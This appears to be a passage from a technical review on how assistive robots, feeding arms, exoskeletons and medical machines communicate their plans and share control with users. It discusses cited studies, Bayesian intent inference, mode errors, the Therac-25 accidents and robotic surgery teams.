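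Other tests also found a gap between planning and execution. In *WatchAct* (2026), a simulated robot that received a correct plan picked up the right box but put it in the wrong basket. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a real service robot had valid plans for all ten tasks but completed only six, because it failed to recognise things or lost track of its position. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), a model succeeded in 76.2% of runs when it could move objects directly, without an arm. With the arm, one system succeeded in 22.5% of runs and the newer Auriga system in 59.2%. These figures measure how often tasks succeeded, not how often a robot's announcements were false. Auriga shows that the gap is shrinking, but a robot that announced its plans would still be wrong too often for someone to rely on what it says when it is working near their face.

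A robot's movement can match its spoken explanation even when the stated reason is not the real one. For example, a feeding arm might say it is waiting because the diner is talking, when it actually stopped because its camera lost the diner's face. The diner would then expect it to wait the next time they talk, and it might not. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in driving software by comparing two versions of a model on 200 scenes. They found that extra training often improved the planned path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. They argue that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary for an honest explanation but not sufficient.

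A better test is to change the stated plan and see whether the movement changes too. Foutter and colleagues give the example of replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right", which should make the car turn right if the words control it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) proposes a similar test for robots. It alters a point in the plan and compares the effect on the movement with chance variation. It also erases the plan's positions to see whether the robot succeeds less often. If neither change has an effect, the plan is not guiding the movement. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cut the written reasoning short at different points to see how much the action depended on the rest. The dependence was generally weaker when the software produced its reasoning in parallel with the movement, probably because the words lagged behind.

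Wu and colleagues also tried to make the movement follow the plan. Their software generates ten possible movements, simulates the result of each, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the result matches the plan's wording. The robot executes the first movement that passes. The check took 347 milliseconds, short enough that a slow feeding arm could run it before each step. Success reached 94–97% on familiar tasks but was 45% with a new camera viewpoint and background, which was still the best result of the methods tested. The predictions came from copies of the same simulator in which the robot acted, whereas a real arm would have to rely on an approximate model of the world. The checking model can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, which is critical when a fork is near a lip.

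### Deriving the statement from the command

A designer can avoid much of this problem by fixing the movement first and deriving the statement from the command that the motors will execute. The software reads the end point, the start time, the speed and any planned contact from the command, and selects a sentence whose conditions they meet. For instance, it may announce that the arm is moving to a body part at position $m$ only if the path's last point $p_N$ satisfies

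$$\lVert p_N-m\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that would not mislead the user. In the bathing example, the last point was at (−4.3, −39.1, 79.3) and the wrist at (−16.0, −49.2, 74.2), in centimetres. The distance is $\sqrt{11.7^2+10.1^2+5.1^2}$, or 16.3 cm. With $\varepsilon$ at 3 cm, the software would reject "to your left wrist" and use "away from your arm" instead.

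The controller should then wait until the announcement has finished before moving the arm. If the planner changes the path in the meantime, the controller cancels the announcement and the software generates a new one. Once the arm is moving, the controller compares its measured position with the announced path. If the two diverge, the announcement is no longer true, and the arm should enter its safe state and signal the change.

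CoRI's results are a reason not to make the sentences too simple. The script in that study also came directly from the planned path, but it always named the nearest body part, however far away it was, and never told people what to do. A feeding arm needs perhaps a dozen sentences, which a language model can help draft, and the designer can check each one before anybody uses the machine. No model then has to write during the meal, which also removes the delay.

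The movement command for a feeding robot's arm contains coordinates, but not the name of the food or the reason for the movement. The word "carrot" comes from the camera software, so the message "I'm picking up the carrot" can be false even if the arm goes exactly where the controller sends it. A small lamp that lights up the selected piece avoids this problem because the diner can see what the piece is. The software should give a reason only if it comes from the rule that triggered the action, for example that a scanner signal stopped the arm.

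### Channels for the bench arm and the feeding arm

Sending the same message through two channels is useful mainly because one of them can fail. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, adding a matching signal to words did not improve accuracy. But their viewers were watching a screen with nothing else to do, so the study could not show how much a second channel helps someone who misses the first. Both signals must come from the same command, or they may contradict each other. Viewers who saw conflicting signals were no less confident than those who saw none, so a contradiction may not make people wary.

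| Moment | Main signal | Second signal | If the main signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench arm brings a part | Projected outline where the part will stop | Tone at least 2 s before the arm moves | The arm uses one handover point painted on the bench |
| Gripper is about to open | Worker feels the grip loosen | Lamp beside the gripper | The gripper stays closed until the worker presses a release button |
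| Bench arm stands still | Lamp that is lit only when the arm cannot restart | The word "Finished" on a display | A dark lamp means the arm may move |
| Feeding arm selects food | Lamp on the selected piece | Spoken name of the food | The fork hovers over the piece and waits |
| Fork is ready to approach | Soft tone at least 2 s before it moves | Vibrating pad where the diner has feeling | The arm uses the pad, or waits at the plate if that fails too |
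| Fork stops short | Spoken "Please sit back" | The same words on a display | The arm returns to the plate |

In any signal, silence or darkness should stand for the more dangerous state. The lamp on the bench arm follows this rule. It is lit only when the arm will not restart, so a burnt-out bulb just makes the worker wait. If a lit lamp meant that the arm may restart, the worker could mistake a burnt-out bulb for a sign that it was safe to reach in.

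The signals in the table suit a worker and a diner who can see and hear. A worker who wears ear protection could use a vibrating wristband instead of the tone, as long as a power tool does not mask the vibration. A diner with poor sight needs to hear the food's name as the main signal, and has to know that the camera software can misidentify the food. A deaf diner could rely on the lamp and the pad. In a loud restaurant, the pad is the better main signal for anyone who can feel it, and it does not interrupt conversation. The diner should be able to choose these settings and try each signal once before the meal, since the designer cannot know where on the body the diner feels vibration best.

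The controller can detect some failures, such as a broken lamp circuit or a lost wireless link to the pad, but it cannot detect that the diner missed the tone because a friend was laughing. The arm should therefore wait for the diner to signal that they are ready before it approaches the mouth. If the diner gives no signal, they may have missed the tone or may not want another bite, and in either case the fork should stay where it is.

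## Reading what the person wants and showing the result

A feeding robot that waits for the diner's signal must recognise that signal. Many users can signal with only a few movements, which they may also need to steer the arm. An assistive arm, wheelchair or exoskeleton therefore has to infer what its user wants from sparse, noisy input. The user needs to know what the machine has inferred before it acts.

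### The evidence a machine has

A joystick gives fairly direct evidence of where a person wants to go, because they push it in that direction. People who cannot hold one may use switches around a headrest, or a sip-and-puff straw that responds to their breath. *Embodied Communication* (Kalinowska, Pilarski and Murphey, 2022) reviews several other sources of evidence. Cameras can follow a person's gaze and posture without attaching anything to the body, although the same movement can serve different goals in different situations. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle activity before the limb moves, and can pick up an amputee's attempt to move a missing hand. Electrodes on the scalp record brain activity, but the signal is so noisy that controlling a robot with it has proved difficult.

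Muscle signals can control a machine in two ways. The motors can follow the strength of the signal, which gives the person direct control but makes it hard to coordinate several joints. Or the software can sort the signals into a few patterns and run a prepared movement for each. The second way has performed better, but a misread pattern triggers an entire wrong movement. For example, an exoskeleton might start to lower its wearer into a seat when they meant to take a step. Muscle activity shows that a leg is about to move, but the software still has to work out whether the wearer wants to sit or walk.

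### Updating the belief

Most systems of this kind keep a list of possible goals and revise the probability of each one as the person's input arrives. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta')\,b_t(\theta')}$$

Here $b_t(\theta)$ is the belief, the probability that the person wants goal $\theta$. The person's input is $a_t$, and the arm's position is $s_t$. $\pi$ is the likelihood that someone who wanted that goal would make that input from that position.

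The software needs a model of people to supply $\pi$. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the 2026 study in which people steered an arm towards one of two boxes, assumes that people mostly push towards what they want and avoid unnecessary effort:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\propto e^{kR(a,s,\theta)}$$

The score $R$ is the distance the push would gain towards the goal, minus a penalty for the size of the push. A larger $k$ describes someone who steers more precisely and pushes less erratically.

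Suppose a diner steers the feeding arm with a chin-operated joystick, and the plate holds a piece of potato and a piece of carrot. Both start at 0.5. The software then takes five readings, each of which has a probability of 0.6 if the diner wants potato and 0.4 if they want carrot. The belief in potato becomes

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5+0.4^5}=\frac{0.0778}{0.0778+0.0102}\approx0.88$$

None of the five readings was strong evidence. The high figure comes from multiplying them together, as if each were a separate piece of information.

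### Blending the two commands

Once it has a belief, the software computes its own command towards the likeliest goal and mixes it with the person's:

$$a=\beta\,a_H+(1-\beta)\,a_R$$

The person's command is $a_H$, the software's is $a_R$, and $\beta$ is the person's share of the control. At $\beta=1$ the person steers alone, and at $\beta=0$ the machine is fully automatic. Many systems lower the person's share as the software becomes more confident. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* the rule is

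$$\beta=\beta_{base}-\alpha\gamma(\beta_{base}-\beta_{min}),\qquad \alpha=\max\left(0,\frac{b-b_{thresh}}{1-b_{thresh}}\right)$$

The confidence factor $\alpha$ is 0 until the belief $b$ passes a threshold. The distance factor $\gamma$ rises from 0 when the arm is far from the goal to 1 when it is close. The simulation in that study used a baseline of 0.6, a minimum of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. With a belief of 0.88, $\alpha$ is about 0.71, so if the distance factor is 0.5, the diner's share is $0.6-0.71\times0.5\times0.4$, or about 0.46. The table follows the example from the start, with the distance factor fixed at 0.5.

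| Readings so far | Belief in potato | Diner's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

After the fourth reading, the diner has less than half the control. If they pushed exactly against the software and just as hard, the arm would still move slowly in the software's direction. Each contrary push also lowers the belief, so after five readings it would take two such pushes to bring the diner's share back above half.

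The paper describes the rule's baseline as preserving full user control, but a baseline of 0.6 gives the software 40% of the command even when it has no estimate of what the person wants. The software also takes over completely when the person lets go of the controller. This is meant to let people delegate, and it spares those who find a joystick tiring to hold. But a diner might also let go because they are coughing, and the fork would then keep moving under automatic control.

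In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), by contrast, the arm moves only while the person operates the joystick. This is safer near the face, but delegating to the robot is reasonable at the plate, where a mistake only wastes a piece of food.

### A confident mistake

If the diner wanted carrot and a tremor produced the five readings, the software would still assign 0.88 to potato. It would also cut the diner's share to 0.46, just when the diner most needs control.

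The arithmetic goes wrong because it treats the readings as independent. *Legible Shared Autonomy* ran its controller 30 times a second, so five readings take a sixth of a second, and one involuntary jerk could produce all five. If the software counted the jerk as a single reading, the belief would be 0.60 and the diner's share would stay at 0.60.

A designer can also allow for input that carries no information. If half of this diner's readings are involuntary and equally likely under either goal, each reading favours potato by only 0.55 to 0.45. After five readings, the belief is 0.73 and the diner's share is 0.53. This helps with tremor that pushes equally in all directions, but not much if weakness on one side of the neck keeps pulling the joystick towards the potato, because the software reaches the same wrong answer a little later. To correct for that pull, the designer needs recordings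 of how this person's input differs from what they meant.

### Input the person did not intend

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, made such recordings for the sip-and-puff straw. Their straw distinguishes four breaths (hard sip, soft sip, hard puff and soft puff). Two of these move the robot and the other two change which direction it can move in. Fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one breath into another. Their model separates the breath the person intended, $i$, from the breath the sensor measured, $m$:

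$$p(a\mid m)\propto p(a)\sum_i p(m\mid i)\,p(i\mid a)$$

Here $a$ is what the person wants the robot to do. The term $p(i\mid a)$ reflects how well the person remembers which breath triggers which action, and $p(m\mid i)$ reflects how often a breath comes out as a different one. The researchers measured both for each participant by displaying commands on a screen and recording the responses.

In a simple example, a soft puff moves the arm forward, a hard puff changes its direction, and the person always remembers which is which. One in five of their soft puffs comes out hard by mistake, and nine in ten of their hard puffs come out hard as intended. The sensor registers a hard puff at a point where the person would want to go forward nine times out of ten. The weight for "forward" is $0.9\times0.2=0.18$, and the weight for "change direction" is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. The probability that the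 person meant to go forward is therefore two thirds, even though the sensor registered a command to change direction.

If the software calculated a high enough probability that a command was a slip, it could either block the command or replace it with the one it inferred the person had intended. Ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths using each method and using no assistance. They finished fastest, succeeded most often and reported the lowest workload when the software replaced commands. Blocking was slower than no assistance, probably because people had to stop and work out which commands the software would accept. Without assistance, some successful attempts took up to three times as many changes of direction setting as necessary.

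The set paths made the inference much easier than it would be at a meal, because the software had the best next command at each moment, whereas a diner may change their mind about the carrot. Gopinath and colleagues count it as an advantage that the software fixes slips by replacing commands without the user's awareness, but the user then cannot notice a bad replacement. A wrongly replaced command also moves the fork somewhere the diner did not ask for, while a wrongly blocked one leaves it where it is. Blocking is therefore the better method near the mouth, even though it is slower.

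More recent feeding robots let users design signals that they are unlikely to make by accident. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) worked with two "community researchers", future users who help design the system, one in each of two homes. One has a spinal cord injury and very limited neck movement, and signals readiness by holding their mouth open for a long time, because talking to friends would trigger an ordinary open-mouth signal. The user records a few examples of the gesture and a few of other movements, and a language model writes a program to tell them apart. The user can then test it with the arm in front of their face and no utensil in the gripper.

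*WAFFLE* (2025) instead uses wearable sensors to estimate when the diner is ready for the next bite. Human carers use similar cues, such as chewing, talking and head movements. The user sets a threshold that determines how readily the arm comes forward. However, the training data came from 14 people without motor impairments, and only two people with impairments took part in the final evaluation. That is too few to show how well the method works for people who chew or move their heads in unusual ways.

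### Help that reveals the belief

A person steering with a blended command may not notice that the software has inferred what they want. Collier and her co-authors asked 24 people to compare pairs of grasps with different amounts of help. When the software's share differed by 0.1, most people thought the amounts were equal. The difference had to reach 0.2 before more people answered correctly than incorrectly. In the potato example, the software's share rises by 0.14, so many diners might not notice.

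*Legible Shared Autonomy* addresses this by making the helping movement itself show which goal the software has inferred. It adapts the idea of legible movement, but where earlier planners shaped a whole path in advance, this one picks a new movement at every time step. Each candidate movement $a_R$ gets a score

$$L=\log\pi(a_R\mid s,\theta^*)-\log\max_{\theta\ne\theta^*}\pi(a_R\mid s,\theta)$$

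where $\theta^*$ is the goal with the highest belief. If somebody heading for the potato would be three times as likely to make the movement as somebody heading for the carrot, $L$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The controller chooses the movement with the largest value of $\lambda L$ minus the remaining distance to the goal. At $\lambda=0$ it gives ordinary help along the shortest path, and larger values make it favour clarity over speed.

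The robot therefore uses the same model of people, $\pi$, to interpret the person's pushes and to predict how the person will interpret the arm's. If the model is wrong about a particular user, both the interpretation and the prediction can be wrong.

In the simulation, 20 people used a game controller to move a dot towards one of two neighbouring goals, which lay in almost the same direction from the start. Each person made five attempts with each of three settings. The program paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred.

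| Simulation, 20 people | Ordinary help, $\lambda=0$ | Medium, $\lambda=5$ | High, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rated how intuitive it was (out of 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Rated the collaboration (out of 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary help, people could tell which goal the software had inferred little more than half the time. The medium setting produced nearly all of the improvement. Some participants found the stronger movement of the high setting clearer but too assertive, and preferred the medium one.

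In the second test, 15 people steered a real arm at up to 5 cm/s, with ordinary help or with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=1$, the average size of their joystick input, which the researchers call control effort, fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91). Total input, estimated by multiplying average input by duration, therefore fell by only about 18%. Ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 and of collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17.

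The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask which goal it had inferred, because they thought stopping it midway would be risky. The figures of 96% and 99% therefore apply only to the dot on the screen. The researchers also interpret the close correlation (0.93) between the two ratings on the real arm as proof that perceived understanding drives good collaboration, but people who liked a run may just have given it high marks on both questions.

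The study's largest gap is that it did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. The authors acknowledge that assertive movement could make a wrong inference easier to see but also harder to ignore. In the tremor example, the fork would swing clearly towards the potato, so the diner would notice the mistake sooner but have less than half the control. Lower effort is also a benefit only if the software infers the goal correctly, because people who relax their grip leave more of the task to it. The tests involved only two goals, and the paper does not report that any participant had a motor impairment.

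### Touch and stiffness

A machine that is already touching its user can communicate through force. Kalinowska and colleagues describe the two standard methods. Under impedance control, the machine measures how far the person has moved and responds with a force, much like a spring. Under admittance control, it measures the person's force and responds with a movement. The simplest form of the first is

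$$F=K(x_0-x)$$

where $x_0$ is the planned position, $x$ the actual one and $K$ the stiffness. If a rehabilitation robot has a stiffness of 100 N/m and the patient's hand is 3 cm off the planned path, the patient feels a push of 3 N, about the weight of a large apple. At 1,000 N/m the push is 30 N.

A designer could therefore let the stiffness rise with the controller's estimated probability that it has read the person's intent correctly, so that help feels firmer when the estimate is more certain. The person feels the direction and strength of the machine's command at once, without looking at anything. But a stiff joint also restricts the person. If an exoskeleton's controller misclassifies the wearer's movement as an attempt to sit, the wearer will feel the mistake clearly and may be unable to resist it. Unintended input is also a problem for admittance control, which turns the force of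 a tremor into movement unless the software filters the tremor out.

Kalinowska and colleagues point out that these methods only negotiate the current movement and cannot coordinate a task. A push does not convey the goal or the reason for pushing. A patient who feels a rehabilitation robot resist therefore needs a display or a therapist to tell them whether to push harder or stop.

### The sense of agency

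People want some control for its own sake. Psychologists call the experience of causing events through one's own actions a sense of agency. In Collier and her co-authors' comparison of grasps, participants also rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As the robot's share of control rose, these ratings fell and the robot's path became shorter. Across 120 attempts, a higher sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). Some attempts with a lot of help still combined a short path with a fair sense of agency, so the two do not always conflict.

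Collier and colleagues also propose measuring the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement, which a machine could do while it is running. If the software wants to go 40 degrees to one side of where the diner is pushing, a share of 0.6 for the diner gives an angle of about 16 degrees, and a share of 0.46 gives about 22. Attempts with large angles tended to have low agency scores. A large angle that persists may also mean that the software's belief is wrong, so a designer could have the arm slow down and ask, though nobody has tested this use of the measure.

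When participants could set the amount of help themselves with a dial, it stayed near the halfway mark, where it had started, in about 54% of attempts. People could turn the dial before or during an attempt, but in two thirds of attempts they did not change it after starting. These settings are weak evidence of how much help people want. The participants came from a university's general pool of volunteers, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users, whose sense of agency may differ.

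The evidence on whether disabled users prefer more automation is mixed. In a three-week study that Collier and colleagues cite, people with spinal cord injuries made much less effort with a fully automatic arm but were more satisfied with manual control. In *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, Matsumoto and Riek (2022) cite two studies of feeding in which participants preferred less automation in one and more in the other. They also cite a study in which people did not prefer the more automatic mode, although they acknowledged it was safer.

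Part of the disagreement may come from differences between people and between meals. For *FEAST*, Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. One wanted the robot to pick the bites during social meals. Another said "hitting a switch and then waiting for something to happen" made them feel they were no longer in control. Others expected their preferences to change as their energy varied during the day or their illness progressed. A fixed division of control between user and robot cannot suit all of them, so the user should be able to change it.

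*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), a study of shared control by people with limited arm movement, draws on earlier research to argue that users accept a robot more readily when they have enough oversight to feel secure and can predict its next movement. Feeling secure matters because people abandon devices they dislike, but it does not show that a device is safe.

### Meals outside the laboratory

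Home trials of feeding robots began with very few users. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that a large two-armed robot fed Henry Evans, a disabled man in California, 70 times without an anomaly over three days in his house.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account. Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with the robot in an office, conference room or cafeteria. The user chooses food by touching a point on a live picture of the plate, so the arm does not guess what they want. The software then outlines three possible pieces, because a touch on a heap of pasta could mean one piece or several. A dot shows roughly where the fork will go in. The user accepts an outline or touches another point.

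The arm picked up food in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. A typical bite took from one to almost two and a half minutes, compared with less than half a minute for people without disabilities. Even so, users generally rated their control over the timing and choice of bites higher than with a human carer. Five of the six agreed that they were confident they would remain safe.

One of the six, a man who operates his phone with a mouth joystick, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Face detection was the weak point. Reflections from his forehead made the software detect faces where there were none, until a carer put a cap on his head. When the lighting remained bad, he did not want the fork "nearing my eyes" by itself, so he steered it himself. He later changed the arm's waiting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork straight to his mouth.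 He could predict this movement completely and control it with one button, without relying on face detection.

He also found that he could watch television while eating with the robot but could not work, because he had to keep paying attention to the robot. A mouth joystick adds another difficulty because users cannot operate it while chewing or talking.

Jenamani and colleagues tested *FEAST* for five days with their two community researchers, who ate six meals alone, in front of the television or in company. Both said it gave them more control and independence than their human carers did. Its screen shows the bite the software has selected, and the user can change it. If nobody responds within 10 seconds, the arm picks up the food. Before bringing the fork to the face, however, the system asks the user to confirm, says "Please open your mouth when ready", and waits until they do.

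These results are encouraging about control but provide much less evidence about safety. Researchers were present at the meals Nanavati and colleagues describe, and one of them watched the software. The home users in both projects helped design the robots and co-authored the papers. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) compares the two systems and concludes that no robot yet combines social dining with individual settings for a wide range of users.

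### Motion, screen or question

No trial has compared, with the same users and the same machine, the ways a robot can show what it believes a person wants. The studies above still give designers some idea of what each method can do.

| Method | What the person learns | Cost to the person | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Which goal the arm is heading for | A slightly longer task | The goals lie in line, or there is no room to swing |
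| Stiffness | Which way the machine is pushing, and how firmly | Less freedom to move | Several goals lie in the same direction |
| Screen | The exact piece, and the alternatives | Looking away from the arm | The person cannot see or operate the screen |
| Question | What the software proposes, with a chance to refuse | An answer every time | The person is chewing, talking or in the middle of a movement |

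Motion and stiffness suit continuous steering, because the person gets the information while steering, which they have to do anyway. A screen is better when a diner is choosing among several pieces of food on a plate and the arm can wait. Matsumoto and Riek add that many people misinterpret statements about probability, which is another reason to outline the potato on the screen and leave out the figure 0.88.

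A question takes time and attention, so the arm should ask only when a mistake would cost more. If $b$ is the belief in the likeliest goal, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-b)\,C_{wrong}>C_{ask}$$

Suppose a wrong bite wastes 70 seconds and a question takes 5. If the arm's belief that the person wants the potato is 0.88, the expected waste from acting on it is about 8 seconds, so the arm should ask. Above about 0.93, it can pick up the potato without asking.

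This works only if the software's estimate is accurate for that user. The designer can check the log for occasions when the software gave a food a probability of about 90%, and calculate how often the person really wanted that food. If the software has been treating a tremor as evidence of what the person wants, the figure will be well below 90%, and the arm should prompt the person more often.

The calculation does not apply when the fork approaches the mouth. A mistake there could injure the diner, so the arm should always wait for their signal. An exoskeleton's wearer cannot answer in the middle of a step, so while they are still standing firmly on both feet, its controller has to prompt them to choose between sitting and walking.

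## Modes and transfer of control in medical machines

The same movement by an exoskeleton's wearer can have different effects depending on the mode the wearer has chosen. Leaning forward might make the exoskeleton take a step in walking mode but straighten both knees in standing-up mode. Researchers call it a mode error when someone loses track of the mode and gives a command that is right for the mode they think the machine is in but wrong for the actual one.

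### Why modes cause trouble

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats mode errors as a breakdown between person and machine. They occur only when the user loses track of the mode and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes. A designer can therefore reduce mode errors by removing modes or making the current one obvious.

Much of the research on modes comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, drew on studies of pilots in "glass cockpit" airliners, where screens and computers replace many of the dials. More modes make the aircraft more flexible, but the pilot has to know more about the system and keep checking which mode it is in and what it is doing. The automation can also change modes by itself, so the pilot can't determine the current mode just by remembering the last command.

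In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One explanation the French investigators considered likely was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. In that mode the same digits command a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as the crew would have intended.

### The Therac-25

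The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how these machines gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 had two treatment modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam of electrons over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a much stronger beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed much of their intensity. *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the article, puts the beam current in X-ray mode at about 100 times that in electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the beam was set for X-rays while the electron equipment was in place, the patient would receive far too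 much radiation. Similar machines traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator was preparing to treat a man's upper back with 180 rads of electrons. She sat at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. Most treatments used X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e".

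| Operator's action | What the operator saw | What the machine was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Typed "x" | X-ray mode | Setting the beam for X-rays, which took about 8 seconds |
| Changed it to "e" | Electron mode | Moving the turntable to the electron position but leaving the beam at its X-ray settings |
| Pressed return to keep the other values | "Verified" and "beam ready" | Waiting to fire with settings that did not match |
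| Pressed "B" for beam on | "Malfunction 54", a treatment pause, and 6 of 202 dose units delivered | Giving a massive overdose |
| Pressed "P" to proceed | The same message and the same apparent underdose | Firing again as the patient was getting up |

The fault appeared only when the operator typed quickly. One part of the software set the beam and checked for changes only at the start of the 8 seconds. Another part read the corrected mode and moved the turntable. Apparently nothing compared the beam setting with the turntable position. Leveson and Turner took this explanation from the manufacturer's account and caution that it leaves some questions unanswered.

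Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, although nobody can determine the exact amount. The patient died five months after the overdose.

The dose display was wrong because the machine could not measure such a strong beam. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, each mode had its own radiation sensor, which worked only within the range expected for that mode. *The Operator Interface*, another sidebar to the article, adds that the software did not tell the operator when the beam exceeded a sensor's range. The software also treated the fault as a pause, which the operator could clear up to five times by pressing one key, rather than a suspension, which required a full reset. The operator's manual did not explain the error code.

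Both of the operator's commands were right for the machine state shown on her screen. Unlike in an ordinary mode error, she had not lost track of the mode. The screen showed only the mode she had requested, so looking at it more carefully would not have helped. A mode display should be based on measurements of the machine's actual state, in this case the turntable's position and the beam's settings, and should show a fault if they disagree.

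The accident also supports putting physical safeguards first. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, students edited the settings in unusual ways that sometimes blew its fuses three times a week, but the patients were in no danger because independent circuits kept the beam off. In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, the manufacturer put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion. The analysis excluded programming errors, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. The manufacturer added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 in the 1987 recall.

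Better communication could have prevented only part of the harm. On the day of the March accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio link was broken, so the operator could not tell that the patient was in trouble when she pressed "P". Three weeks later the fault happened again with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard the noise and rushed in, but the patient still died from the overdose.

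### Surgeon, assistants and robot

In robotic surgery, the surgeon's console is usually 2 to 5 metres from the patient, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review. Assistants at the table change the instruments and work close to the robot's arms. A pedal on the console may switch the hand controls between the instruments and the camera. A surgeon who thinks the controls are in camera mode could move an instrument by mistake. Assistants cannot see from the table which mode the surgeon has selected.

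*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2024 review, describes several studies of robotic surgery teams. Tiferes and colleagues analysed recordings of live operations and found that surgeons and bedside assistants communicated mostly without words, helped by screens that showed everyone the surgeon's view. Interruptions took up 20% of the operating time. Noise, microphone trouble and unfamiliar colleagues made communication worse.

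Two small studies cited in *Integration of robotic surgery into routine practice*, a 2014 research protocol, found that teams talked more during robotic surgery than during ordinary keyhole surgery, particularly about where organs were and how to handle the instruments. The effect was stronger in less experienced teams. More talk may therefore mean that the team is struggling to share information that everyone at the table could once see.

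Schiff and colleagues found that each increase of one standard deviation in the team's perceived communication problems was associated with 51 ml more blood loss and 31 more minutes of surgery. However, a difficult operation could cause all three. In *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, Wong and Crowe (2023) identify the surgeon's separation from the patient and team as the main contributor to disruptions. They say only that disruptions may be linked to errors.

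Disruption counts do not measure how often a team came close to injuring someone. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2025 review, describes a more serious incident in which a curved needle caught on the port through which instruments enter the body. The surgeon could not feel the resistance, and the needle broke off inside the patient, which led to a long search. The review also reports frequent coordination problems when teams place the ports and dock the robot by connecting its arms to the ports. Docking also transfers control, because staff position the arms by hand beforehand and the surgeon moves them from the console afterwards.

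The 2026 review recommends a briefing before every operation and "closed-loop confirmation", in which the person receiving a message repeats it back. For example, an assistant might say that they are about to remove the left instrument, then reach for it only after the surgeon has repeated this and let go of the controls. The review borrows these methods from aviation and the nuclear industry. They are sensible and take little effort, but that does not show how many injuries they would prevent in robotic surgery.

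### Patient, therapist and robot

With a rehabilitation robot, the patient, the therapist and the software may all affect the same movement. Suppose a robot for exercising the knee can carry the leg along a set path, resist the patient's effort or follow the leg freely. In the resisting mode the patient has to push hard. If the therapist switches to the following mode and the patient doesn't notice, the same push could straighten the knee abruptly.

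A therapist who lifts the patient's leg off the robot's set path may also mistake the robot's resistance for muscle stiffness and push harder. A display that shows the robot's force separately would help, as would a handle switch that makes the motors follow the leg whenever the therapist guides it.

The designer should decide in advance whose command takes priority when the patient and the therapist give conflicting ones. One reasonable rule is that either the patient or the therapist can stop the movement or reduce the force, but only the therapist can increase the force, and nobody can change the mode until the leg is at rest and the patient has been told. The IEC requirement to plan for an operator's loss of situation awareness is a reason to examine these conflicts, but it does not specify which rule to use.

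### Automated insulin delivery

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The system has no visible movement from which its user could infer what it is doing. It can run all night while the user sleeps, then return control to the user when the sensor fails.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding guidance on devices that use sensor feedback to control a bodily variable by adjusting the delivery or removal of energy, drugs or other substances. It covers ventilators that adjust oxygen automatically, but not surgical robots that only follow the surgeon's hand movements.

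The guidance recommends that users be able to see the current and past modes, and what the device needs before it can enter or leave an automatic mode. The device should show how much treatment it has delivered and warn users when it is approaching its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without achieving its goal.

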